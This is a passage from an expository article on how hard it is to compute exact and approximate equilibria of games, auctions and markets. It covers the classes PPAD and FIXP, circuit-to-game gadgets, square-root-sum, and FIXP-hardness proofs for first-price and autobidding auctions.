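The 2026 algorithm removes these limits when the bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution. It searches for a single number, the expected payoff U of a bidder whose value is 1. Given U, it works down from the highest bid. In the three-bidder auction, the highest bid is 1/2, and a bidder with value 1 who bids it earns (1 + a + a²)/6, where a is the jump point. Setting this equal to U determines a, and therefore what a bidder with value a earns. That bidder must earn the same by bidding 0, which determines the lowest value at which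 bidders bid 0. In an equilibrium, that value must be 0.

| Trial value of U | Jump point a | Payoff at a from bidding 1/2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.582 | 0.052 | too low: a bid of 0 always earns at least 0.066 at a |
| 1/3 | 0.618 | 0.079 | bids of 0 start at value 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.662 | 0.113 | too high: bids of 0 start only at value 0.099 |

The algorithm can therefore repeatedly halve the range of possible values of U. Thirty halvings determine U to within about 10⁻⁹. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues had to prove that the jump points depend continuously on U, because otherwise the search could skip over the equilibrium. An error in U can grow by an enormous factor as the algorithm works down through the bids, but the number of halvings needed grows only with the number of digits in that factor.

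If n bidders may bid any amount, a bidder with value v bids, in the exact equilibrium, v minus the integral from 0 to v of (F(t)/F(v))ⁿ⁻¹, where F(t) is the probability that a rival's value is at most t. When F is piecewise polynomial, the 2026 paper computes this strategy exactly, as a quotient of polynomials on each interval. When an algorithm can only look up individual values of F, the paper replaces the integral with a sum. For three bidders with uniform values and ten steps, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.715 instead of the exact 2/3. The resulting strategy is an ε-equilibrium and stays within ε of the exact bid at every value, so it is both a weak and a strong approximation. The number of lookups is proportional to 1/ε, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

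## How hard is it to find an exact equilibrium of a game?

Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for a class of search problems called PPAD. This means that the problem is in PPAD and that every other problem in PPAD can be efficiently translated into it, so an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. With three or more players, finding an epsilon-equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, but finding an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXP, a larger class of problems whose solutions can be irrational. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete or FIXP-complete problem.

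### Why the usual classes do not fit

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check efficiently. It does not capture the difficulty of finding an equilibrium, because the answer to "Does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. In 1991, Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou defined TFNP, a class of search problems in which every input has a solution and the solution is a short string that a computer can check in polynomial time.

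A two-player game always has an exact equilibrium that can be written as a list of short fractions, and checking it only requires computing expected payoffs. An epsilon-equilibrium of a game with more players can also be written down and checked this way. But the only equilibrium of the √13 game contains irrational numbers, so it can't be written as a list of fractions. Each number can instead be described by a polynomial and an interval, but in general the polynomials can be far longer than the description of the game. FIXP therefore drops the requirement that a solution be a string.

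### PPAD: finding the end of a path

Papadimitriou defined PPAD in 1994 through a problem called End-of-Line. The input is two small programs that describe a huge graph whose nodes are all the strings of n bits. Given a node, the first program computes its proposed successor and the second computes its proposed predecessor. The graph has an arrow from u to v if the first program outputs v when given u and the second outputs u when given v. Every node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated nodes.

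The node 00…0 has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends. With three bits, the arrows might be 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 and 001 → 111, plus a cycle between 010 and 100. Then 110, 001 and 111 are all correct answers. An answer always exists because the path from 00…0 must end somewhere. Checking an answer takes only a few runs of the two programs. But with 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ nodes, and the path may be too long to follow.

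PPAD contains the total search problems that can be efficiently translated into End-of-Line. The Lemke-Howson algorithm gives such a translation for two-player games. The stops on the algorithm's path are the nodes, and a rule that Michael Todd published in 1976 determines the path's direction from the current stop alone. Scarf's method gives a translation for epsilon-equilibria, with small cells as the nodes.

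### FIXP: fixed points of circuits

Etessami and Yannakakis define FIXP through algebraic circuits. A circuit is a list of gates, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values, or takes their maximum or minimum. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the constants are rational, and the circuit must never divide by zero. If the outputs also lie between 0 and 1 and there are as many outputs as inputs, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. A search problem is in FIXP if it can be efficiently translated into finding such a fixed point.

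A circuit with only two gates can have an irrational fixed point. If the first gate computes s = x × x and the second computes 1 − s, a fixed point satisfies x = 1 − x², so x = (√5 − 1)/2. This is also the jump point in the auction with three bidders and two bids.

A circuit of this kind can compute Nash's adjustment rule, so finding an equilibrium is in FIXP. The following gates update player 1's probability x₁ in the √13 game, where player 1 gains f₁ = −x₂x₃ + 2x₂ − 1 by playing the first strategy instead of the second. The last column shows each gate's output if all three players start by playing each strategy with probability ½.

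| Gate | Operation | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | x₂ × x₃ | | 1/4 |
| g₂ | 2 × x₂ | | 1 |
| g₃ | g₂ − g₁ | | 3/4 |
| g₄ | g₃ − 1 | f₁ | −1/4 |
| g₅ | 1 − x₁ | probability of the second action | 1/2 |
| g₆ | g₅ × g₄ | first action's payoff minus the average | −1/8 |
| g₇ | x₁ × g₄ | | −1/8 |
| g₈ | 0 − g₇ | second action's payoff minus the average | 1/8 |
| g₉ | max(0, g₆) | first action's gain | 0 |
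| g₁₀ | max(0, g₈) | second action's gain | 1/8 |
| g₁₁ | x₁ + g₉ | | 1/2 |
| g₁₂ | 1 + g₉ | | 1 |
| g₁₃ | g₁₂ + g₁₀ | divisor | 9/8 |
| g₁₄ | g₁₁ ÷ g₁₃ | new x₁ | 4/9 |

Players 2 and 3 need similar gates. At the equilibrium, f₁ is 0, so both gains are 0 and the last gate returns x₁ unchanged.

A translation from one FIXP problem to another must convert solutions of the new problem, which consist of real numbers, back into solutions of the original. To keep this conversion simple, each number in the original solution must be a linear function, with rational coefficients, of a single number in the new one. Rational solutions then convert to rational solutions, and close approximations convert to close approximations.

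Problems in the class FIXP_a require only a strong approximation. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) applies both FIXP and FIXP_a to auctions, as described in the next section.

### How to turn a circuit into a game

To show that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class, we translate in the opposite direction, from a circuit to a game. We feed the circuit's outputs back into its inputs, which gives a generalized circuit, a system of gate equations that must all hold at once. Each variable becomes the probability that some player chooses their first action.

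Suppose a gate requires z = g(x, y). We add two players, W and Z, who choose their first actions with probabilities w and z. W gains g(x, y) − z by choosing its first action instead of its second, and Z gains 2w − 1 by doing the same.

- If g is greater than z, W plays first for certain. Then Z does too, so z = 1. This is possible only if g is greater than 1.
- If g is less than z, W plays second for certain. Then Z does too, so z = 0. This is possible only if g is negative.

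So z equals g when g is between 0 and 1, and otherwise z is whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer to g. We call this "clamping" g. Clamping also gives a maximum, because max(x, y) is x plus the clamped value of y − x.

W's payoff may contain z in other ways. If W gains x − zy, the equilibrium has z = x/y, provided y is positive and at least as large as x. If W gains c − zz′, where z′ is a copy of z, then z = √c.

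If g is x + y, x − y or x/2, W's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve one opponent, so the game is polymatrix. The game stops being polymatrix if g is xy, because W's payoff then depends on two opponents jointly.

In an epsilon-equilibrium the gates are slightly inaccurate, but for g between 0 and 1 the error of a gate is less than 4ε. If g − z were 4ε or more, W would play first with probability at least 3/4, because otherwise W could gain more than ε. Z would then gain at least 1/2 by playing first, so z would be at least 1 − 2ε and g would be greater than 1. The same argument in the other direction shows that z − g is also less than 4ε.

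Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and then Chen, Deng and Teng, used gadgets like these to prove that finding an equilibrium of a game is PPAD-hard. They start from End-of-Line and draw its paths as thin tubes inside a cube. They then define a continuous function on the cube that moves every point noticeably, except near the unknown ends of the tubes. Linear gates and comparisons are enough to compute this function, and small errors are harmless because even an approximate fixed point reveals an end. Finding an epsilon-equilibrium of a polymatrix game is therefore PPAD-hard.

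The last step replaces all these players with two. Each W's payoff depends only on players who represent variables, and each variable player's payoff depends on only one W. So the row player can stand in for all the variable players, and the column player for all the W players. An action now consists of a player to represent and a choice between that player's two actions. The row and column players also play a matching game for much higher stakes, in which the column player tries to name the same number as the row player, who tries to avoid a match. They must therefore spread their probability almost evenly over the players they represent, and the small gadget payoffs determine how they divide each share between the first and second actions.

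This packing does not work for product gates, because the payoff of a column action is linear in the row player's probabilities and so cannot contain the product of two of them. With three players, a payoff can contain the product xy, because one player can hold x and another a copy of y. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that three-player games can make every gate equation hold exactly, including products, so finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete. Strong approximation is FIXP_a-complete.

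### Circuits without products

Etessami and Yannakakis also define Linear-FIXP, which allows only addition, subtraction, maximum, minimum and multiplication by rational constants. They prove that Linear-FIXP equals PPAD, which formalizes the link between linearity and rational solutions.

Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so to show that PPAD problems fit into Linear-FIXP, it is enough to consider two-player games. Nash's rule does not work here because it multiplies and divides unknowns even with two players (gates g₆, g₇ and g₁₄), but a simpler rule does. In Nash's two-by-two game, the row player gains 17q − 7 by choosing a instead of b, and the column player gains 9 − 16p by choosing α instead of β. The simpler rule replaces p with the clamped value of p + 17q − 7, and q with the clamped value of q + 9 − 16p. A player's probabilities stay the same exactly when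 the player is indifferent or already plays the preferred action with certainty, so the fixed points are exactly the equilibria. The only one in this game is p = 9/16 and q = 7/17. For a player with more than two actions, the rule adds each action's payoff to its probability, subtracts the same amount from every result, and replaces negative numbers with 0. The amount is chosen so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

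In the other direction, we start with a Linear-FIXP circuit and use Scarf's method to find a point that the circuit barely moves. Each maximum or minimum gate selects one of its two inputs at that point. If we fix these selections, the circuit becomes linear, and a linear program finds the point with the smallest error, which is the distance the circuit moves it. This error is a fraction whose denominator is at most a known number D, so it is either 0 or at least 1/D. If the starting point had an error below 1/D, the smallest error must be 0, and the linear program has found an exact fixed point.

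For example, let F(x) = max(1/4, 1 − 2x). The point 0.333 is nearly fixed, since F(0.333) = 0.334. The max gate outputs 1 − 2x there, and solving x = 1 − 2x gives the exact fixed point, 1/3.

Every problem in Linear-FIXP therefore has a rational solution with a polynomial number of digits. The √13 game shows that no such circuit can describe three-player equilibria in general. Membership in PPAD requires solutions that are short as well as rational. The squaring chain in the previous section has only rational probabilities, but some need more than a thousand binary digits.

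### The linear-OPT-gate

Many proofs that an equilibrium exists have each participant optimise, taking the others' choices as given, and then apply a fixed-point theorem. Such a proof is hard to turn into a circuit of the kind above because these circuits compute only continuous functions, and the best choice can jump. In Nash's game, the row player chooses p to maximise p(17q − 7), so the best p jumps from 0 to 1 as q passes 7/17.

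The clamping rule avoids the jump by also taking p as an input. The clamped value of p + 17q − 7 is usually not the best choice of p, but if the rule leaves p unchanged, p is optimal.

The linear-OPT-gate by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues extends this idea to many unknowns. It finds a point x in a bounded region that minimises a convex function subject to linear constraints Ax ≤ b. The entries of b can be variables of the circuit, but those of A must be constants, since the gate cannot multiply unknowns. The slope of the function must be piecewise linear, which allows linear and quadratic objectives. Like the clamping rule, the gate returns a correct answer only at a fixed point of the whole circuit, but the answer isn't needed anywhere else.

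The gate can also enforce conditional constraints, such as "if this action earns less than the maximum, its probability is zero". An existence proof built from these gates therefore also shows that there is a rational solution and that finding one is in PPAD. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues apply this method to the following problems.

- **Games:** two-player and polymatrix games, and more generally games in which each player maximises a concave function with piecewise-linear slopes. These include traffic games in which the delay on each road is a piecewise-linear function of the traffic.
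- **Games with mistakes:** approximate "proper" equilibria of two-player and polymatrix games, in which players make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones.
- **Markets:** exchange markets with linear utilities, and markets in which utilities and production are sums of piecewise-linear concave functions, one for each good.
- **Auctions:** second-price pacing with budgets.
- **Fair division:** dividing a cake so that nobody prefers someone else's piece, and dividing rent so that every housemate prefers their own room at its price.

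Before this, researchers mainly used one of two methods. The first was to write the problem in a form that Lemke's path-following algorithm can handle. The path may go to infinity without reaching a solution, so each new application needed a proof that this could not happen. The second was to compute an approximate solution and round it, which required a new rounding argument for each problem.

The gate does not generally apply to games with three or more players, because the objective then contains products of the opponents' probabilities. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues had earlier designed a more powerful gate that can multiply. It can be used to show that a problem is in FIXP, but not that the problem has a rational solution.

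### Comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number

PPAD and FIXP describe how hard problems are relative to each other. Etessami and Yannakakis also relate strong approximation to the much older square-root-sum problem, which asks whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k, given positive whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k. This problem comes up in geometry, for example in deciding whether a route through points with whole-number coordinates is longer than some limit.

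Rounding can hide whether a sum of square roots exceeds an integer. To four decimal places, √3, √20 and √23 are 1.7321, 4.4721 and 4.7958, which add up to exactly 11. The actual sum is about 11.0000183.

Comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number requires computing the roots to enough digits. For example, to compare √3 + √20 + √23 with 11, we can multiply the eight numbers 11 ± √3 ± √20 ± √23. The square roots cancel, so the product is a nonzero whole number. None of the eight is larger than about 22 in absolute value, so the smallest is at least about 1/22⁷, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and ten or eleven digits are enough. But with n square roots there are 2ⁿ numbers to multiply, and this argument shows only that exponentially many digits are enough. Nobody has proved that a polynomial number is always enough.

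A game can do the comparison exactly. Divide everything by 8, so that the roots become probabilities, and use the square-root gadget for each one. For √3/8, player W gains 3/64 − yy′ by playing first, where y is the probability that a player Y plays first and y′ is that of a player who copies Y. The only equilibrium has y = √3/8, or about 0.217. Each root takes four players, Y, W, the copier and the copier's own W. Finally, add a player who gains

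y₁ + y₂ + y₃ − 11/8

by playing first, where the three probabilities represent the three roots. This difference is about 0.0000023. It is positive, so in the only equilibrium of this 13-player game, the last player plays first with probability 1. If the sum had been less than 11, the probability would have been 0. A strong approximation within 0.49 is therefore enough to tell the two cases apart.

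An ε-equilibrium isn't enough to answer the question, because the last player loses only 0.0000023 by making the wrong choice. For ε = 0.00001, a strategy profile in which that player always plays second can still be an ε-equilibrium.

An exact tie would leave the last player indifferent, but it is easy to detect. *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (Elder, 2026) shows that the sum can equal a whole number only if every dᵢ is a perfect square.

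Etessami and Yannakakis prove that three players are enough. For any ε > 0, they construct a three-player game with a single equilibrium. In that equilibrium, one action has probability 0 or at least 1 − ε, depending on the answer to the square-root question. For ε = 0.01, approximating the equilibrium to within 0.49 gives this action a probability of at most 0.49 in the first case and at least 0.50 in the second, which settles the question. Strong approximation to within any constant below 1/2 is therefore at least as hard as square-root-sum.

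The same is true for a problem called PosSLP, which asks whether the whole number computed by a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, is positive. The number can be far too long to write out, since each multiplication can double its length. With an efficient algorithm for PosSLP, an ordinary computer could efficiently simulate one that does each exact arithmetic operation in a single step, however long the fractions are. Etessami and Yannakakis also show that computing a particular binary digit of an equilibrium probability, such as the one in position 2¹⁰⁰, is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem.

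### Upper bounds

In the other direction, the halving search in the previous section, which repeatedly tests whether a polynomial system has a real solution, finds a strong approximation using only polynomial memory. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory, and it contains NP. Etessami and Yannakakis knew of no better bound for FIXP in general.

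*∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) improves on this bound by showing that the question about polynomial systems belongs to the counting hierarchy, which is contained in PSPACE. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the proof. The hierarchy starts with the class PP, which contains questions that ask whether more than half of a huge collection of quick checks succeed. At each further level, the checks can also use answers from the level below. Meiburg's proof needs only the fourth level. About a week later, OpenAI produced a similar proof, listed in *OpenAI Math* (2026), that needs the 26th level.

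The halving search uses a number of queries that is polynomial in the size of the game and the number of digits. Combined with Meiburg's theorem, it solves strong approximation in polynomial time with an oracle for the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. This does not give a practical algorithm, but it suggests that the problem is easier than the hardest problems in PSPACE.

Square-root-sum and PosSLP were already known to be in the counting hierarchy. Meiburg also lowers their position within it, showing that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with access to PP answers can solve both. Nobody has shown that either problem is in P, the class of questions with polynomial-time algorithms, or even in NP. *Convexity is overrated* (November 2026) proves that finding shortest paths on four-dimensional polytopes is at least as hard as square-root-sum, and notes that the new bounds do not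 settle whether either problem is in P or NP. On 25 November 2026, Elder still described a polynomial-time algorithm for square-root-sum as a longstanding open problem. Elder also explains that OpenAI's new linear-programming algorithm does not provide one, because using it would require a constraint such as x ≥ √3, which puts the square root itself into the input.

### Potential games

A potential game has a function of everyone's actions, called the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. One example is a game in which all players receive the same payoff. A combination of actions with the highest potential is an equilibrium in which no player randomises, so every potential game has a rational equilibrium.

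If a potential game is given as a payoff table, we can find an equilibrium in which no player randomises by searching the table. Some potential games, such as traffic games on a large network, have much shorter descriptions. For these, finding such an equilibrium is complete for PLS, the class of problems that we can solve by making one improvement after another until no single change helps. Finding a mixed epsilon-equilibrium is complete for CLS, the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD.

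An ε-equilibrium can be far from any exact equilibrium. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that even with three players who all receive the same payoff, ε may have to be as small as 1/2^(2ⁿ) to guarantee closeness to an exact equilibrium. This result strengthens a similar one by Etessami and Yannakakis for general games and has a simpler proof.

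Anagnostides and colleagues mainly study perfect equilibria, which remain reasonable when players occasionally make mistakes. Suppose two players each choose between two actions, and each receives 1 if both choose the first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But it is not perfect, because the first action is better if there is any chance that the other player chooses it by mistake. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, with three players, it is NP-hard even to check whether a given equilibrium is perfect. For polymatrix potential games, however, finding a perfect equilibrium is in CLS.

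### Anonymous games

For anonymous games with any fixed number of actions, polynomial-time algorithms find strategies from which no player can gain more than about 1/n⁰·⁹⁹ by deviating, where n is the number of players. However, Liu (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete even with only three actions per player. Strong approximation, which means finding strategies close to an exact equilibrium, is FIXP_a-complete. With two actions, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete when ε is exponentially small.

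The difficulty in the proof is that gates must use the probabilities of particular players, while payoffs in an anonymous game depend only on how many opponents choose each action. Products are easier to handle: if two opponents choose A with probabilities p₁ and p₂, a payoff of 1 when both choose A and 0 otherwise has expected value p₁p₂.

To single out one player, Liu gives the players different known probabilities that act as labels. For example, let the actions be A, B and C, and suppose that opponent 1 chooses C with probability 1/2 and opponent 2 with probability 1/4. Consider a payoff equal to the number of opponents who choose A, with its sign reversed if exactly one opponent chooses C. If a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities of A, the average payoff is

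a₁(1 − 2 × 1/4) + a₂(1 − 2 × 1/2) = a₁/2.

The payoff depends only on the counts, but its average varies with opponent 1's probability and not with opponent 2's. In the full construction, other payoffs force the players to follow their labels exactly.

### Hylland–Zeckhauser assignment

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a mechanism in 1979 for assigning goods without money, such as rooms to students. There are as many people as goods, and each person receives one. Everyone gets an artificial budget of 1 and buys a lottery, which gives them a probability of receiving each good. Each person's probabilities must add up to 1. An equilibrium consists of prices and lotteries such that everyone has a best lottery they can afford and the probabilities for each good add up to 1 across people.

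The following example has five people and five rooms, two of which are identical. The table shows the equilibrium lotteries and what each room is worth to each person.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Each of the two rooms 3 | Room 4 | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42.5% room 1, 57.5% room 4 |
| Persons 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 28.8% room 1, 71.2% a room 3 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 57.5% room 2, 42.5% room 4 |
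| Person 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 42.5% room 2, 57.5% a room 3 |
| **Price** | 2.353 | 1.739 | 0.454 | 0 | |

Let v be person 4's probability of getting room 2. Person 4 spends the whole budget on this room, so its price is 1/v. Only persons 1 and 4 take room 4, so person 1 gets room 1 with probability 1 − v, and its price is 1/(1 − v). Person 5 gets the remaining probability of room 2, which is 1 − v, and spends the rest of the budget on a room 3. If q is the price of a room 3, this gives (1 − v)/v + vq = 1, or q = (2v − 1)/v². Persons 2 and 3 each get room 1 with probability v/2, so their budget condition is

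(v/2)/(1 − v) + (1 − v/2)q = 1.

Substituting for q gives 5v³ − 9v² + 7v − 2 = 0. This equation has no rational root, so v, which is about 0.575, is irrational. The prices are irrational because a budget of 1 buys a probability of 1/p at price p, and clearing the market involves sums of such quotients.

Vijay Vazirani and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium of the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism is in FIXP and conjectured that it is FIXP-complete. Liu, Tao and Yan (2026) prove the conjecture in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*. They write the equilibrium conditions of a three-player game as quadratic fixed-point equations, express these as sums of quotients, and build a market in which people's budgets produce the quotients. Each equilibrium probability of the game is a linear function, with rational coefficients, of one probability in the market. The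 market that corresponds to the √13 game therefore has no rational equilibrium.

Finding an approximate equilibrium is also PPAD-hard if the allowed error is below some fixed positive constant. This follows from a result that OpenAI proved in 2026, also listed in *OpenAI Math*, that gate equations remain PPAD-hard to solve approximately even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may fail. With utilities between 0 and 1, however, Liu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium in which nobody overspends, or falls short of their best affordable lottery, by more than about 0.076.

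The proof by Liu and colleagues settles the FIXP-hardness of Hylland–Zeckhauser equilibria, which *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (November 2026) still lists as open. The paper lists two other problems that are in FIXP but not known to be FIXP-hard. One is finding equilibria of exchange markets in which buyers can substitute goods for each other at a constant elasticity. The other is dividing a cake into one connected piece per person without envy, when algebraic circuits describe how people value the pieces.

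## How hard is it to find an exact equilibrium of an auction?

Finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete for first-price auctions with subjective beliefs, where bidders may hold different beliefs about the same rival. It is also FIXP-complete for second-price throttling, second-price pacing with return-on-investment (ROI) constraints, and sponsored shopping. For second-price pacing with budgets, it is only PPAD-complete.

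An auction with only irrational equilibria shows that the exact problem is not in PPAD, but it does not show that the problem is as hard as every problem in FIXP. For example, the earlier auctions with three or more bidders and allowed bids of 0 and 1/2 have only irrational equilibria, but these are easy to approximate because repeated halving finds any number of digits of their jump points in polynomial time.

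A proof of FIXP-hardness must translate every problem in FIXP into an auction. It therefore needs gadgets, which are groups of bidders whose equilibrium behaviour satisfies an equation such as z = x² exactly for every x between 0 and 1. Nobutaka Shimizu points out in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* that PPAD-hardness of approximation does not provide such gadgets. A proof about approximate equilibria can replace a curve with short straight segments and treat the difference as error, but a proof about exact equilibria cannot.

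### Choosing the gates

These proofs start from generalized circuits, the systems of gate equations introduced earlier. Each variable lies between 0 and 1 and is the output of exactly one gate. The equations may form cycles, as in x₁ = 1 − x₂ and x₂ = min(1, 2x₁), whose only solution is x₁ = 1/3, x₂ = 2/3.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that for circuits with only the gates 1 − u and min(1, u + v), it is PPAD-complete to find values that satisfy every gate up to some small constant error. Adding the gate u² makes the exact problem FIXP-complete. A proof that exact equilibria of an auction are FIXP-hard to find therefore only has to make the auction reproduce a few simple functions, at least one of them nonlinear.

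### A copying gadget in a first-price auction

In 2021, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that in first-price auctions with subjective beliefs, finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete and finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some small constant ε. The exact problem is in FIXP because a circuit of polynomial size can compute the rule that adjusts the jump points.

The hardness proof uses ten bidders per gate and five allowed bids. With all values and bids multiplied by 5, the bids are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and values go up to 5. A bidder represents a number x by switching from a bid of 1 to a bid of 2 when its value reaches 7/3 + x/3.

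Suppose we want bidder i to copy the number x that bidder j represents. Let i believe that every bidder other than j has a value below 1 and so must bid 0, since nobody may bid above their value. Let i also believe the following about j.

- With probability 1/3, j's value is between 1.5 and 1.75, where j bids 1.
- With probability 1/3, j's value is uniform between 7/3 and 8/3, where j bids 1 below the switching point and 2 above it.
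- With probability 1/3, j's value is between 3.25 and 3.5, where j bids 2.

So i expects j to bid 1 with probability p = 1/3 + x/3 and to bid 2 otherwise. A bid of 1 then wins with probability p/2, and a bid of 2 wins with probability (1 + p)/2. At value v, bidder i is indifferent between them when

(v − 1)p = (v − 2)(1 + p), or v = 2 + p = 7/3 + x/3.

Bidder i therefore switches at the same value as j. If x = 0.6, for example, both switch at about 2.533.

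Small changes to the beliefs produce other gates. If the middle interval runs only from 7/3 to 5/2, i expects j to bid 1 with probability 1/3 + min(1, 2x)/3, so the gadget doubles x. The gate 1 − x is harder to build, because in the copying gadget a later switch by j always leads to a later switch by i. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues reverse the direction by passing the number through a helper's switch from a bid of 2 to a bid of 3.

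Bidder j's beliefs do not involve i, so j can be the input to any number of gadgets without changing how j bids. But j might still switch somewhere outside the range from 7/3 to 8/3. In a circuit with cycles, we can't rule this out by working through the gates in order, because no gate comes first. Three copying gadgets in a row solve this problem, because the last output lies in the correct range whatever the first input does.

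### Why the product gate is (1 + x)(1 + y)/4

To multiply two numbers, the construction uses a bidder with two relevant rivals. Suppose these rivals bid 1 with probabilities p and q, and otherwise bid 2. A bid of 2 wins outright if both rivals bid 1, half the time if one of them does, and a third of the time if neither does. Its winning probability is

(1 + (p + q)/2 + pq)/3 = (3/4 + (p + 1/2)(q + 1/2))/3.

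Because of ties, the winning probability contains pq + (p + q)/2, which equals (p + 1/2)(q + 1/2) − 1/4. The gadget's beliefs make p = 1/20 + 11x/20, so p + 1/2 = 11(1 + x)/20, and q depends on y in the same way. The winning probability therefore contains the product (1 + x)(1 + y). To obtain xy directly, p + 1/2 would have to be 0 when x = 0, but then p would be −1/2, which is not a valid probability.

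Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues write that it is unclear how to simulate plain addition or multiplication. They instead use the gate (1 + x)(1 + y)/4 and prove that, together with 1 − x and min(1, 2x), it suffices for both hardness results. Helper bidders convert the winning probability into a switching point and rescale it.

The same auction proves both results because any ε-equilibrium with ε at most 1/100,000 gives numbers that, on the original scale, satisfy every gate to within 500ε. An exact equilibrium, where ε = 0, therefore gives numbers that satisfy every gate exactly. The hard auctions have only five bids and simple distributions, but many bidders. When the numbers of bidders and bids are fixed, the 2021 algorithm described earlier is efficient.

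### Common and correlated beliefs

In the copying gadget, bidder i is certain that everyone except j will bid 0, while other bidders have different beliefs. If all bidders share the same beliefs, they all compete with one another and the gates interfere. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues therefore left open how hard it is to find an epsilon-equilibrium when beliefs are common and values are independent. They suggested that the problem might belong to a smaller class than PPAD, such as the intersection of PPAD and PLS.

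Xi Chen and Binghui Peng proved PPAD-completeness for this case in 2023, but with a complicated tie-breaking rule instead of a random draw. In 2024, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues returned to subjective beliefs and random tie-breaking, in auctions with finitely many values. They proved that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete and that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

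Correlated values make the disagreement unnecessary. In 2025, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that deciding whether an approximate pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard when all bidders share one joint distribution of values. In their construction, bidders have positive values at the same time only if they belong to the same gate. A bidder may be the output of one gate and an input to another, so the construction makes the input role much less likely. If it is 100 times less likely, a bidder who sees a positive value is about 99% sure of being an output, and the approximation error covers the remaining 1%. The method works for logical formulas, whose gates have an order, but it does not directly extend to exact equilibria, which allow no error, or to circuits with cycles, which have no order.

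Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, prove that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the priors are correlated. They first prove the same for a new game they call the hypergraph discrete first-price auction. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2025) show that hardness for mixed equilibria with finitely many values carries over to pure equilibria with continuous values.

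The FIXP-completeness result for first-price auctions covers only subjective beliefs. Shimizu's November 2026 summary of the literature lists no hardness result with random tie-breaking for the standard case in auction theory, where bidders have common beliefs and independent values.

### A reciprocal from a budget

Two papers from November 2026 settle how hard it is to find an exact equilibrium in the automated markets with irrational equilibria. Shimizu proves that the problem is FIXP-complete for second-price throttling, second-price ROI pacing and sponsored shopping with budgets. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria*, by Yiyang Huang, Zhengyang Liu and Yonglei Yan, proves the same three results and a fourth, for sponsored shopping with ROI constraints.

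Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the second-highest bid, which is the maximum of the minima of all pairs of bids. This is a piecewise linear function of the bids, so the nonlinear equations have to come from the spending limits.

Throttling shows this most directly. A buyer that sometimes stays out spends exactly its budget, so its entry probability is its budget divided by its average payment when it enters. Suppose a buyer with a budget of 1 bids 2 on each of two goods, and each good has one rival, which bids 1. The first rival always enters, and the second enters with probability t. The buyer pays 1 + t on average when it enters, so it enters with probability 1/(1 + t). The second rival pays nothing for the second good, because it wins only when the buyer stays out.

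This simple gadget can't represent every number between 0 and 1, because a buyer with a positive budget never has an entry probability of 0. Shimizu therefore represents x by the entry probability (1 + x)/2, which lies between 1/2 and 1. A helper makes the output use the same encoding. The table shows this gate's bids and budgets, all multiplied by 8 to make them whole numbers.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Budget |
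|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 156 | – | – | set by its own gate |
| Helper | 312 | 156 | 6 | 104 |
| Output | – | 78 | 156 | 48 |
| Guard | – | 75 | 3 | 8 |

The guard wins only when no other bidder enters, so it never pays and always enters. Let t, h and z be the entry probabilities of the input, the helper and the output.

- When the helper enters, it pays 156 on good 1 if the input also enters. On goods 2 and 3 together, it pays 78 whether or not the output enters. Its average payment is 78 + 156t, so h = 104/(78 + 156t).
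- When the output enters, it pays 6 on goods 2 and 3 if the helper enters, and 78 if the helper stays out. It also pays 18 on other goods. Its average payment is 96 − 72h, so z = 48/(96 − 72h).

Substituting t = (1 + x)/2 gives h = 4/(6 + 3x) and then

z = (1 + 1/(1 + x))/2.

The output therefore represents 1/(1 + x). For x = 1/2, the entry probabilities are t = 3/4, h = 8/15 and z = 5/6, and the output represents 2/3.

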